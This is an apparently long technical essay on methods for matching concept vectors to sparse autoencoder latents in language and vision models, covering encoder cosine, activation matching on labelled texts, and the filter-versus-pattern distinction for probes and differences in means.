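Cosine similarity divides this difference by the lengths of $e_j$ and $v$. Dividing by the length of $e_j$ is sensible, because a latent with a long encoder row has large pre-activations on everything. But this scaling doesn't account for how much the pre-activation varies from text to text. A given rise in the average means more for a latent whose pre-activation is otherwise steady.

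If $v$ is a probe's weight vector, matching it to encoder rows compares two detectors. A latent in a ReLU SAE is a linear classifier that fires when $e_j \cdot x + b_j > 0$, and the probe predicts the concept when $v \cdot x + b > 0$. Probe weights, like encoder rows, tend to tilt away from the directions of interfering features, so it makes sense to compare the two. In the example with $c = 0.6$, a probe that ignores $f_2$ completely would have a cosine of 1 with the ideal encoder row but only 0.8 with the ideal decoder column.

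### Twenty-six first letters

The best-known use of encoder cosine is the first-letter experiment by Chanin and colleagues. They prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of words and recorded its activations at those words. They then matched a latent to each letter's probe and measured how well the latent's firing predicted the letter on words held out from training. In their clearest example, latent 6510 in a layer 3 SAE had an $F_1$ of 0.81 for words that start with S. Performance varied widely between SAEs, and none performed as well as the probes.

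In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues compared encoder cosine with sparse probing using a single latent. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and kept the latent with the largest positive weight. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 0 to 9, the two methods chose latents with nearly identical average $F_1$ scores, whether plotted by layer or by the number of active latents per token. They concluded that any reasonable method would probably find the same latent in most cases, and kept encoder cosine because it is simpler and takes less computation.

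This is good evidence that encoder cosine can find a useful detector without using latent activations. It is weaker evidence that the two methods agree, because the comparison uses average scores, which could be the same even if the methods chose different latents for several letters. It is not evidence that encoder rows work better than decoder columns. For one layer 0 SAE, the appendix plots the cosine between each probe and every decoder column, and most letters have one or two latents that stand out there too. First letters may be an easy case, where a single latent is so closely aligned with the concept that the choice of vector makes little difference.

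Even for first letters, taking only the nearest latent sometimes misses another that covers part of the same concept. In the same layer 0 SAE, two encoder rows align with the probe for L. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l and the other on tokens that start with a capital L. This is feature splitting, where an SAE divides a general feature among several more specific latents. Using two latents instead of one raised the sparse probe's $F_1$ for L by about 0.08, and further latents added less than 0.01 each. Researchers should report more than the top match, because the second- and third-highest cosines would reveal a case like this.

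Chanin and colleagues also checked whether the matched latents affect the model's answers. They set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for a random other letter to its usual level. In the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this often made the model give the new letter, though the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. So a latent matched by its encoder row may also have a useful decoder column, at least where one latent is clearly aligned with the concept.

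### What the cosine leaves out

A latent can have the best possible encoder row and never fire. The cosine $\cos(v, e_j)$ compares two directions, whereas the pre-activation also contains two lengths and a bias:

$$p_j = \|e_j\|\,\|x\|\cos(e_j, x) + b_j.$$

Two latents with the same encoder row have the same cosine with every concept vector, even if their biases are −1 and −10. If the concept raises $e_j \cdot x$ from 0 to 5, the first latent's pre-activation rises from −1 to 4, which makes it a good detector. The second's rises from −10 to −5, so it stays inactive. In a JumpReLU SAE, the learned threshold has the same effect as a more negative bias.

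The length of $x$ also affects whether a latent is active. Naihin and Stambler (2026) studied this in *Size Doesn't Matter*, using SAEs with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch of tokens rather than for each token. If encoder rows have length 1 and there is no bias, an activation of length 100 that has a cosine of 0.3 with a latent's encoder row gives a pre-activation of 30, while an activation of length 50 with a cosine of 0.5 gives 25. If BatchTopK can keep only one of the two, it keeps the 30, although that token's activation is less aligned with the encoder row.

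Naihin and Stambler trained a standard SAE on Qwen3-8B and another whose encoder scores each latent mostly by cosine. Some of the standard SAE's latents had no counterpart in the other SAE, and these fired 22 times as much on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations as on the quarter with the shortest. Such latents partly detect length, which the cosine between $v$ and their encoder rows doesn't measure. The model makes little use of length, since it rescales activations before most of its computations. When they swapped the directions of activations between random tokens, the model's predictions changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths.

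The cosine-scored SAE could have learned to depend on length as much as a standard SAE does, but after training it depended on length only weakly. On eight classification tasks, its single best latent averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 67% for the standard SAE. The standard SAE was slightly better at detecting sentiment, where length seems to carry useful information. Encoder cosine should predict firing better in an SAE of this kind, though the bias and competition among latents still affect which ones fire.

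That competition also affects ordinary TopK SAEs. Within one token, $\|x\|$ multiplies every latent's dot product equally, but the encoder rows can have different lengths. An encoder row of length 2 with a cosine of 0.3 to the activation has a larger dot product than one of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5. Whether the matched latent fires therefore depends on every other latent in the SAE, which a comparison between $v$ and a single encoder row can't take into account.

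A low encoder cosine can also be misleading, because a latent can detect a concept well even if its encoder row differs from the concept's probe. Two linear detectors with quite different weights will classify inputs in nearly the same way if activations hardly vary along the directions in which the weights differ. An encoder row also depends on which neighbouring features the SAE has learned to ignore, so it can differ from a probe trained on a narrow data set.

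### Passing the concept vector through the encoder

Treating $v$ as an activation and running it through the encoder usually works worse in practice than taking the cosine, even though the result, $\sigma(e_j \cdot v + b_j)$ for every latent, accounts for most of what the cosine omits, including the bias, the length of the encoder row and the selection rule. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* shows why with a difference-in-means vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B.

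The paper encodes this vector and, for comparison, a vector of zeros. Four of the five most active latents are the same for both. Latent 4888 is the most active in each case, at 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for the zero vector. Latent 15603 is second or close to it, at 36.3 and 35.9. Nearly all of this activation comes from the biases, so any short vector would produce it, whatever concept the vector represented.

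Encoding a difference in means goes wrong because it adds the bias back. In the equation for $e_j \cdot v$, the bias cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

Scaling $v$ up to the length of a typical activation makes the bias relatively smaller but doesn't solve the problem. Activations contain default components that are present whatever the text. For example, activations on ordinary text are strongly negative in the direction of latent 4888, and the SAE has learned a large positive bias to offset this. The subtraction that produces $v$ removes the default components, and multiplying $v$ by a constant can't bring them back, so the bias has nothing to offset. The encoder ranking described earlier for the Qwen3-1.7B refusal vector has this weakness because it relied on scaling. The case for latent 2191 therefore rests mainly on the other evidence.

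Negative components cause a separate problem. Of the latents that fired on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the prompts without the behaviour. An accurate description of $v$ would give these latents negative values, but the encoder can only give them zero. It can also produce false positives. Latent 14004 fires strongly on the non-corrigible prompts, so $v$ points away from it. Latent 3517 points nearly the opposite way to latent 14004, with a cosine of −0.82, so encoding $v$ activates latent 3517 even though it rarely fires on the actual prompts.

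Going back to encoder cosine removes the bias problem but not this one. Latent 3517's encoder row can have a high cosine with $v$ even if the latent's pre-activation is well below zero on the non-corrigible prompts and slightly below zero on the corrigible ones.

Some alternatives avoid the encoder. Gradient pursuit, for instance, searches for a small set of decoder columns that add up to $v$. This avoids the bias problem, but the method still has to allow negative amounts of each column and choose between latents that point in nearly opposite directions. The paper proposes a simpler remedy, which is to encode the original activations and subtract afterwards:

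$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} z_j(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} z_j(x).$$

This differs from $e_j \cdot v$ only in applying $\sigma$ before averaging. The encoder receives the kind of input it was trained on, so the bias, the threshold, the length of $x$ and the competition between latents all affect the score as they should, and $\Delta_j$ can be negative. A latent that never fires scores zero, however well its encoder row aligns with $v$. The paper leaves testing this method to future work and notes that encoding two sets of activations may increase the effect of the SAE's errors. The method also requires the labelled texts themselves, and a researcher who has those can match latents to the concept without using $v$.

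## The case for matching on activations over labelled text

To call a latent "the French latent" is to predict that it fires on French text and not on other text. The most direct test is to run both kinds of text through the model and the SAE and see when the latent fires. The latent's activation $z_j$ includes the bias and other influences on firing that a cosine between the concept vector $v$ and the latent's weights leaves out. On this view, researchers should skip $v$ and compare $z_j$ with the labels, because $v$ reduces a labelled data set to one direction, and matching that direction to the weights is only an indirect way to estimate how well the latent's firing matches the labels.

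### From labelled texts to a score

The researcher first needs texts with the concept and texts without it (negatives), and the choice of negatives largely determines what a match means. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) give the example of "politician" in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A unit that responds to anything political will look like a politician detector if the data set contains only people's names, and a unit that responds to any person will look like one if the negatives are random tokens. Wu and colleagues added hard negatives to the AxBench test sets, which are texts that use a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense.

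The next step is to pool each latent's token activations into one number per text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use only the last token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, average over all tokens, which was slightly more accurate in their tests than taking the maximum. Wu and colleagues take the maximum when they select a latent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, count the concept as present if the share of tokens on which the latent fires exceeds a threshold. Any pooling loses information. For example, a latent for French nouns and a latent for French verbs both fire somewhere in almost every French text, so pooled activations don't distinguish either of them from a latent for French.

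Each latent then gets a score for how well its pooled activation agrees with the labels. Three scores are common:

- The difference in mean activation between the two groups, which is the $\Delta_j$ of the previous section.
- AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher value than a random text without it. Ties count as half, so an uninformative latent scores 0.5.
- $F_1$, after a threshold has turned the pooled activation into a yes or no.

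The difference in means can rank latents differently from AUROC and $F_1$. Suppose latent A fires on 10% of the texts with the concept, at strength 50, and latent B fires on 90% of them, at strength 4, while neither fires on any other text. The difference in means is 5 for A and 3.6 for B, so A ranks higher. But B ranks higher on AUROC (0.95 against 0.55) and $F_1$ (0.95 against 0.18).

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, uses another score, the mutual information between whether a latent fires and which data set the activation comes from. Both this score and the absolute difference in means, which Kantamneni and colleagues use, are just as high for a latent that fires only when the concept is absent as for one that fires only when it is present. That is harmless if a classifier will later assign the latent a negative weight, but it would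 be a mistake to name such a latent after the concept.

Finally, the researcher selects a latent on one part of the labelled texts and reports its score on another. Karvonen and colleagues use 4,000 texts to select latents and 1,000 to score them. The researcher also needs to set pooling rules and thresholds on data separate from the test data. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings on one layer of Gemma 2 9B with posts from seven Stack Exchange forums, then applied them unchanged to another layer and four more forums.

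### Choosing by description or by labels

AxBench directly tests what labels add. Its concepts are descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, written by language models and published on the website Neuronpedia, so every concept comes with a latent that supposedly represents it. Wu and colleagues measured how well that latent detected the concept, then ignored the description and picked the latent with the highest AUROC on the 144 training texts. They did this for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each Gemma 2 model.

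| Detector | Average AUROC on test texts |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Latent chosen by AUROC on the labels | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 |

Choosing latents by labelled text closed about 90% of the gap between the described latent and the difference in means. The concepts came from the described latents, which should have given those latents an advantage, so many of the descriptions must be poor. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

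The result is less impressive because a classifier that only counts words did almost as well as the best latent. A language model wrote the positive texts with instructions to include the concept, so they probably contain telltale words. AxBench is good evidence that selecting latents with labels gives better detectors than selecting them by description, but weaker evidence that the selected latents represent the concepts. It also doesn't compare them with latents chosen by cosine similarity.

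### When one latent is not enough

A concept may be spread over several latents. Gurnee and colleagues introduced k-sparse probing to study this in neurons, and the method can also be applied to SAE latents. The researcher scores every latent, keeps the best $k$, and trains a logistic regression on only those $k$ activations. Scoring latents one at a time is a shortcut that avoids testing every possible set, since 16,384 latents contain about $10^{19}$ sets of five.

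Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran two versions of this test on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. In the SAEBench version, which uses five data sets, accuracy was 72% with one latent and 85% with five latents. In a version based on the 113 data sets of Kantamneni and colleagues, accuracy was 76% with one latent and 80% with five.

An improvement like this can have several causes, including the split between lowercase and capital L described earlier. More generally, a concept can be a union, where usually only one of several units fires on each example, as when separate units respond to athletes in different sports. It can also be an intersection, where all the units fire together. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model could represent living female soccer players with one unit for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer.

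When a single latent fits a concept poorly, precision and recall help to explain why. High recall with low precision suggests that the latent represents something broader than the concept, or several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it represents something narrower, though absorption also lowers recall.

Large values of $k$ are less useful for matching a concept to individual latents, because a probe on 128 latents may be accurate even if none of them represents the concept on its own. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes still did worse on average than ordinary probes on the activations.

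Even with $k = 1$, the probe's accuracy is an imperfect measure of how accurately a latent fires. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations built from known features. Across these SAEs, single-latent probe accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the decoder columns matched the true directions, but only 0.31 with how accurately the latents fired. This is because a probe fits its own threshold, so a latent can fire weakly on many wrong inputs with little effect on the probe's accuracy. To claim that a latent doesn't fire without the concept, a researcher should compute $F_1$ from whether $z_j$ is above zero.

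### The concept-annotation study

Klotz and colleagues did this with images instead of text. One of their data sets, CUB, contains bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern. The other, COCO, contains everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Each image has a single activation vector, so they needed no pooling.

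Their one-to-one method picks the latent with the highest $F_1$ for each attribute. Their many-to-one method, fully-binary matching pursuit, builds a small group of latents:

1. Start with the list of examples that have the concept.
2. Add the latent whose firing best matches the list.
3. Remove the examples on which that latent fires.
4. Repeat with the examples that remain, and stop when another latent would no longer improve the group's $F_1$, or when the group reaches a set size.

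The group counts as active whenever at least one of its latents fires.

The earlier example of 200 texts, 100 of them French, shows why step 3 matters. Latent A fires on 60 French texts and 20 others, for an $F_1$ of 0.67. Latent B fires on 55 of the same French texts and 15 others, for 0.65. Latent C fires on 35 of the French texts that A misses and on 2 others, for 0.51. A and B score highest, but B fires on no French text that A misses. Matching pursuit picks A, then scores the other latents on how well they pick out the remaining 40 French texts. B now scores zero and C scores 0.91. Together, A and C reach about 0.88 on the full set.

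Groups of up to three latents consistently beat single latents in the study. Using $F_{0.5}$ in step 2 generally gave the best results, because it gives precision more weight than recall and later latents can supply the missing recall. Taking the latents with the highest individual scores worked badly for larger groups. For one type of SAE with 2,048 latents on COCO, ten latents chosen that way scored 0.16 above an untrained SAE, while matching pursuit scored 0.40 above it. With the limit raised to 20 latents, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer. Every type of SAE scored well below ordinary probes, so the latents captured only part of what the image models represent about these attributes.

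Klotz and colleagues tested whether the matched latents respond to the attribute itself. They used an image-editing model to make 2,933 pairs of bird images that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with and without one object. The matched latents should switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. For birds, SAEs with better matching scores tended to do better on this test. For everyday scenes, the correlation was near zero for matching pursuit and negative for one-to-one matching. As several types of SAE grew larger, their matching scores kept improving but their response to the edits got worse. A high $F_1$ on ordinary data therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent tracks the concept.

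### Labels cost effort and contain errors

Activation matching requires labelled texts, but these cost little for concepts that a language model can write about. Wu and colleagues generated examples for less than $0.00006 each, so 144 of them cost under a cent. On one consumer graphics card, Karvonen and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prepare their 35 probing tasks and then about 3 minutes per SAE. A researcher who made $v$ from labelled texts has already done most of this work.

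Errors in the labels matter less than one might expect, provided they are random. If a share $a$ of the texts labelled positive lack the concept, and a share $b$ of those labelled negative have it, a latent's true AUROC of $A$ becomes on average

$$A' = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)(A - 0.5).$$

With 10% errors in each group, 0.95 falls to 0.86. The same formula applies to every latent, so their ranking stays the same if there are enough texts.

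Systematic errors in the labels can change the ranking of latents. Jørgensen and Hansen use the tags on Stack Exchange posts as labels, and people leave out tags for minor topics. A post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without having the tag "Europe", so when a good Europe latent fires on it, the result looks like a false positive. To address this, they use a calibrated $F_1$, which weights false positives as though only one post in a thousand had the tag. This favours a high threshold, so a post counts as a positive only if the latent fires on a large share of its tokens.

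Latents can also help find wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical text and compared it with CoLA, a standard data set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of the latent's apparent false positives really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. On the disputed sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original labels, though the regression had also flagged many of the errors. It is therefore worth reading a latent's false positives before rejecting it.

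### Latents that track something else

A latent can score well by responding to something that merely accompanies the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human from ChatGPT texts in a data set with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers had used only the last token of each text, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the text was translated into French. In the image study, the best match for "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball.

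This is the most serious objection to activation matching, but it also applies to concept vectors. A vector made from the same texts picks up the same accidental patterns, and the logistic regression that Kantamneni and colleagues trained on the human and ChatGPT texts also responded most strongly to punctuation. The remedy in both cases is better data, such as hard negatives, texts from a different source or language, and pairs that differ only in the concept. Such pairs are easier to make by writing text than by editing images, and Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs already have this form.

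### The best of 16,384 latents

With few labelled texts, some latent will fit them by chance. If none of an SAE's 16,384 latents were related to the concept, and their scores were independent and free of ties, each latent would have a 1/252 chance of perfectly separating five texts with the concept from five without it, so about 65 latents would do so. With ten texts of each kind, the best AUROC would typically be about 0.96, and with 72 of each, as in AxBench, about 0.69. Real latents are inactive on most texts, which creates ties and makes these figures too high, but chance matches are still a risk with a few dozen labels.

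Researchers can use held-out texts to detect an inflated score, but they need more positive examples to identify the right latent. Jørgensen and Hansen require at least 50 per tag, a minimum they chose by tuning.

An untrained SAE of the same size gives a useful baseline. In the image study, its matching score rose steadily between 128 and 4,096 latents because there were more chances to match, so Klotz and colleagues subtract it. Trained SAEs clearly beat the baseline in that study. For language models, however, Chanin cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random features did as well as trained ones on sparse probing.

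### Rare concepts need many negatives

Most concepts are absent from most text, so even a low false-alarm rate can make most of a detector's detections false. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of texts with the concept and 5% of the rest. Its $F_1$ is 0.92 if half of the texts have the concept, but 0.26 if only 1% do. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the concept is, so it doesn't show this drop.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many negatives. If a latent never fires on $n$ negatives, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. With 72 negatives this limit is 4%, so for a concept present in 1% of texts, four alarms in five could be false even if the latent never misses. With 3,600 negatives the limit falls to 0.08%, and at least 92% of alarms would be correct. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives per concept in one test, which brought the share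 of positives down to about 1% but hardly changed the ranking of methods.

Random negatives can still miss inputs on which a latent wrongly fires. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected scientific paper titles with an $F_1$ above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are too rare among random tokens to affect the score. For a latent intended as a monitor, a researcher should also run the model on a large unlabelled corpus and read a sample drawn from all the text on which the latent fires.

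### Firing shows no causal role

A latent could fire on every French text without affecting how the model handles French. Neither activation matching nor cosine similarity can rule this out. Evidence of a causal role has to come from an intervention. Wu and colleagues found that latents chosen by labels steered slightly worse than those chosen by description, while Jørgensen and Hansen's latents steered surprisingly well. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed a neuron that responds to French, the model's loss on French text rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

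## Whether the concept vector is a detector or a direction of representation

Subtracting means and training a probe can produce very different vectors for the same concept, even from the same labelled texts. The latent nearest to $v$ then depends on which method produced $v$, as well as on whether $v$ is compared with encoder rows or decoder columns. Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier with classifiers trained on brain recordings, and their analysis suggests which vector to compare with encoder rows and which with decoder columns.

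### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warns against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal is. Suppose one electrode records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the ideal weights are $(1, -1)$. The second electrode gets as large a weight as the first, although the brain signal never reaches it.

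The weights $(1, -1)$ are a filter, the direction that best recovers the signal from the data. The pattern is $(1, 0)$, the direction in which the signal appears in the data. A filter has to pick up the signal and cancel everything else, so it depends on the noise too. If the heartbeat reached the second electrode at half strength, the best filter would be $(1, -2)$, but the pattern would still be $(1, 0)$.

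An SAE uses a latent's encoder row to detect a feature and its decoder column to add that feature to the reconstruction. Jørgensen and Hansen apply the neuroscientists' argument to SAEs and conclude that decoder columns are the more natural representations of features, though they don't test this.

### Turning a filter into a pattern

A filter $w$ gives each activation a score, $s = w \cdot x$. To find the matching pattern, a researcher asks how much each coordinate of $x$ tends to rise when the score rises by one. That is the slope of a simple regression of the coordinate on the score, and the slopes for all coordinates together form the vector

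$$a = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x, s)}{\operatorname{var}(s)} = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^{\top}\Sigma w} \propto \Sigma w,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. Haufe and colleagues prove that this is the only pattern that leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the score. If the brain signal has variance 1 and the heartbeat has variance 9, the transform gives

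$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is the correct pattern.

The transform has a simple result for linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classifier that is optimal when both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean activations with and without the concept, the LDA weights are

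$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Sigma w = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

The pattern of an LDA probe is therefore the difference in means. The $\Sigma$ in the LDA formula is the covariance within each class, while the transform uses the covariance of all the data. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that this difference changes only the length of the pattern. With unlimited data of this kind, logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA.

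The two directions can be far apart. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the classes have means $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so only the first coordinate carries information about the class. But the noise in the two coordinates is correlated, and the LDA weights are proportional to $(1, 2)$, which puts twice as much weight on the uninformative coordinate. The LDA score has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone. However, the weights are a poor guide to where the classes differ, because their cosine with the difference in means is only 0.45.

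In simulations with 64 channels and a strong distractor, the filters correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 to 0.76, and the transformed filters at 0.96 to 0.99. Penalties that kept the weights small or sparse brought the filters closer to the pattern but didn't remove the spurious weights.

The transform also works on probes in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer if copied into a prompt that asks for the answer alone. After the transform, the probes had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference in means. The original probes had a cosine of about 0.30 with their transformed versions in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

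### A rule for matching, and a worked table

This suggests comparing differences in means with decoder columns, and probe weights with encoder rows. The running example of two features along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ shows the benefit. Suppose an SAE has an ideal latent for each feature, and the researcher wants the latent for feature 1. The table gives the cosine of each kind of concept vector with latent 1 and then latent 2.

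| Concept vector for feature 1 | Decoder columns | Encoder rows |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern, $(1, 0)$ | 1.0 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0 |
| Filter, $(0.8, -0.6)$ | 0.8 and 0 | 1.0 and −0.6 |

Latent 1 scores highest in all four cells, so the rule isn't needed to pick the right latent in this ideal case. The rule's advantage is that a perfect match scores 1.0. In the mixed cells the same latent scores 0.8, and it would score much lower if the two features were closer together. A researcher who required a cosine of 0.7 could then reject the right latent.

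The mixed cells are better at ruling out latent 2, which scores exactly 0 in both. When a pattern is compared with decoder columns, latent 2 scores 0.6 only because the two features overlap, so a fairly high cosine for the runner-up doesn't mean that it represents part of the concept. When a filter is compared with encoder rows, latent 2 scores −0.6 because each row subtracts part of the other feature's direction, and someone who ignores the sign would mistake this for a fairly good match.

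A mixed comparison measures how strongly a detector responds to a direction of representation, not whether the two vectors represent the same feature. The dot product of a difference in means with an encoder row is the rise in the latent's average pre-activation when the concept is present. The dot product of a probe with a decoder column is how much the probe's score rises for each unit of the latent's activation.

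Confusing a detector with a direction of representation can lead a researcher to the wrong latent. Suppose there is a third feature along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which happens to be the probe's direction. The feature never occurs in the labelled texts, so training doesn't penalize the probe for responding to it. Latent 3's decoder column has a cosine of 1.0 with the probe, while the correct latent, latent 1, has 0.8, so the researcher names an unrelated latent after the concept. The difference in means gives the correct order, with 1.0 for latent 1 and 0.8 for latent 3. Although the researcher was looking for the concept's latent, the high cosine between the probe and latent 3 does show that the probe would give false positives on the third feature.

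The rule doesn't help when something else always accompanies the concept in the labelled texts. If feature 2 appears at equal strength in every text with the concept and in no others, the difference in means is the sum of both features, and its cosine with each feature's decoder column is 0.89.

### Evidence from vision models

The clearest tests of the two kinds of vector come from image models, where researchers can insert a concept into a picture and measure how the activation changes. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) studied concept activation vectors, as concept vectors are usually called in this field. They stamped dates on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and varied the body parts of synthetic birds. For each picture, they subtracted the activation without the concept from the activation with it and treated the difference as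 the true direction.

In the image classifier VGG16, the pattern vectors were closer than the filters to the true direction at every convolutional layer, on all three data sets. The filters were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Measuring closeness to the true direction somewhat favours patterns, since that direction is itself a difference between activations. But a decoder column is supposed to capture that kind of difference, so this is the right standard for matching decoder columns.

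The choice of vector also affected how well researchers could correct a model. Pahde and colleagues trained VGG16 to stop using the date stamps by penalising its sensitivity along the concept vector. By one standard attribution method, the stamp accounted for 62% of the model's decision before this training. That share fell to 26% with the pattern, but only to 54–60% with four kinds of filter. In another classifier, ResNet18, the share hardly changed with any of the vectors.

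They also built a two-dimensional example in which the model ignores the concept. The pattern correctly showed no sensitivity to the concept, whereas the filter could show positive or negative sensitivity depending on the direction of the unrelated noise. They still recommend filters for detecting a concept.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, go further and learn both directions for each concept, without labels. They model the activation for one patch of an image as

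$$x = S\alpha + D\beta + c,$$

where the columns of $S$ are the directions in which the network writes concepts, the columns of $D$ are distractors, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ hold their strengths, and $c$ is a constant. To read one concept, a filter needs a dot product of 1 with that concept's column and 0 with the distractors. The filter shows where in an image the concept is present. Moving the activation along the concept's column shows how the concept affects the network's prediction. To measure how much a concept in one patch contributes to a prediction, they multiply the filter's reading by the effect of the written direction, so they need both.

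Their names are the reverse of those in SAE research. They call the written direction the "encoding direction" because the network encodes the concept in the activation. In an SAE, the encoder reads from an existing activation.

| Role | Statistics | Doumanoglou and colleagues | SAE | Usual concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the concept | Filter | Decoding direction | Encoder row | Probe weights |
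| Writes the concept | Pattern | Encoding direction | Decoder column | Difference in means |

On synthetic data, their method recovered the true pairs. This supports the idea that a concept needs two directions, but it doesn't show that an SAE's encoder rows and decoder columns estimate those directions well.

### Regularised probes lie in between

Most probes are not pure filters. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, which pulls a probe towards the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker study this with a family of directions,

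$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes and $I$ is the identity matrix. If $\Sigma_W$ has an inverse, $\lambda = 0$ gives the LDA probe. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the difference in means. They measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension within the classes.

In Haufe and colleagues' two-coordinate example, setting the penalty $\lambda = \tau$ raises the probe's cosine with the difference in means from 0.45 to 0.93 and lowers its cosine with the original filter to 0.75. In language models, which have thousands of dimensions, the same penalty leaves the probe much further from the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, and found cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 at the probe end of the family.

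Detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The best directions for steering were much closer to the difference in means. The steering comparison held side effects equal, measured by how much each direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, it initially steered almost as well as the difference in means, but had only 22% to 54% of the effect when the same texts were used for probing and steering.

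The large gap in detection is surprising because the difference in means did as well as a probe on AxBench. Telltale words may make AxBench's concepts easy to detect with any reasonable direction. The distinction between filters and patterns probably matters more for concepts like truthfulness, where the texts differ in many other ways.

With the labelled texts, a researcher can check whether a probe is closer to a detector or a direction of representation by taking its cosine with the difference in means. If the cosine is near 1, it hardly matters which of the two vectors is used, but if it is near 0.3, comparing the probe with decoder columns will understate good matches and may favour the wrong latent.

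### What the covariance transform needs

Turning a filter into a pattern takes little data. The researcher can compute each text's score, then the scores' covariance with each activation coordinate, without building $\Sigma$. The texts should resemble those used to train the probe, since a probe cancels the noise in its own training data. They don't need labels, so the transform is useful to someone who has a probe but not its labelled data. If the labels are available, the researcher can compute the difference in means instead.

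The transform is only approximate for a regularised probe, because it gives $\Sigma(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. In the two-coordinate example with $\lambda = \tau$, the result still has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the difference in means. The transform is unsuitable for a difference in means, which is already a pattern, because multiplying by $\Sigma$ would tilt it towards whichever directions vary most in the data.

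Going from a pattern to a filter is harder because it requires the inverse of $\Sigma$. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer texts than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer texts than dimensions, so they needed $\lambda$. Unlabelled text can provide more data for estimating $\Sigma$. Haufe and colleagues note that a filter built from a known pattern and the covariance of new data can work better than the original filter if the noise has changed but the signal has not. A researcher could use this method to convert a difference in means into a filter suited to the general text on which the SAE was trained, then compare that filter with the encoder rows.

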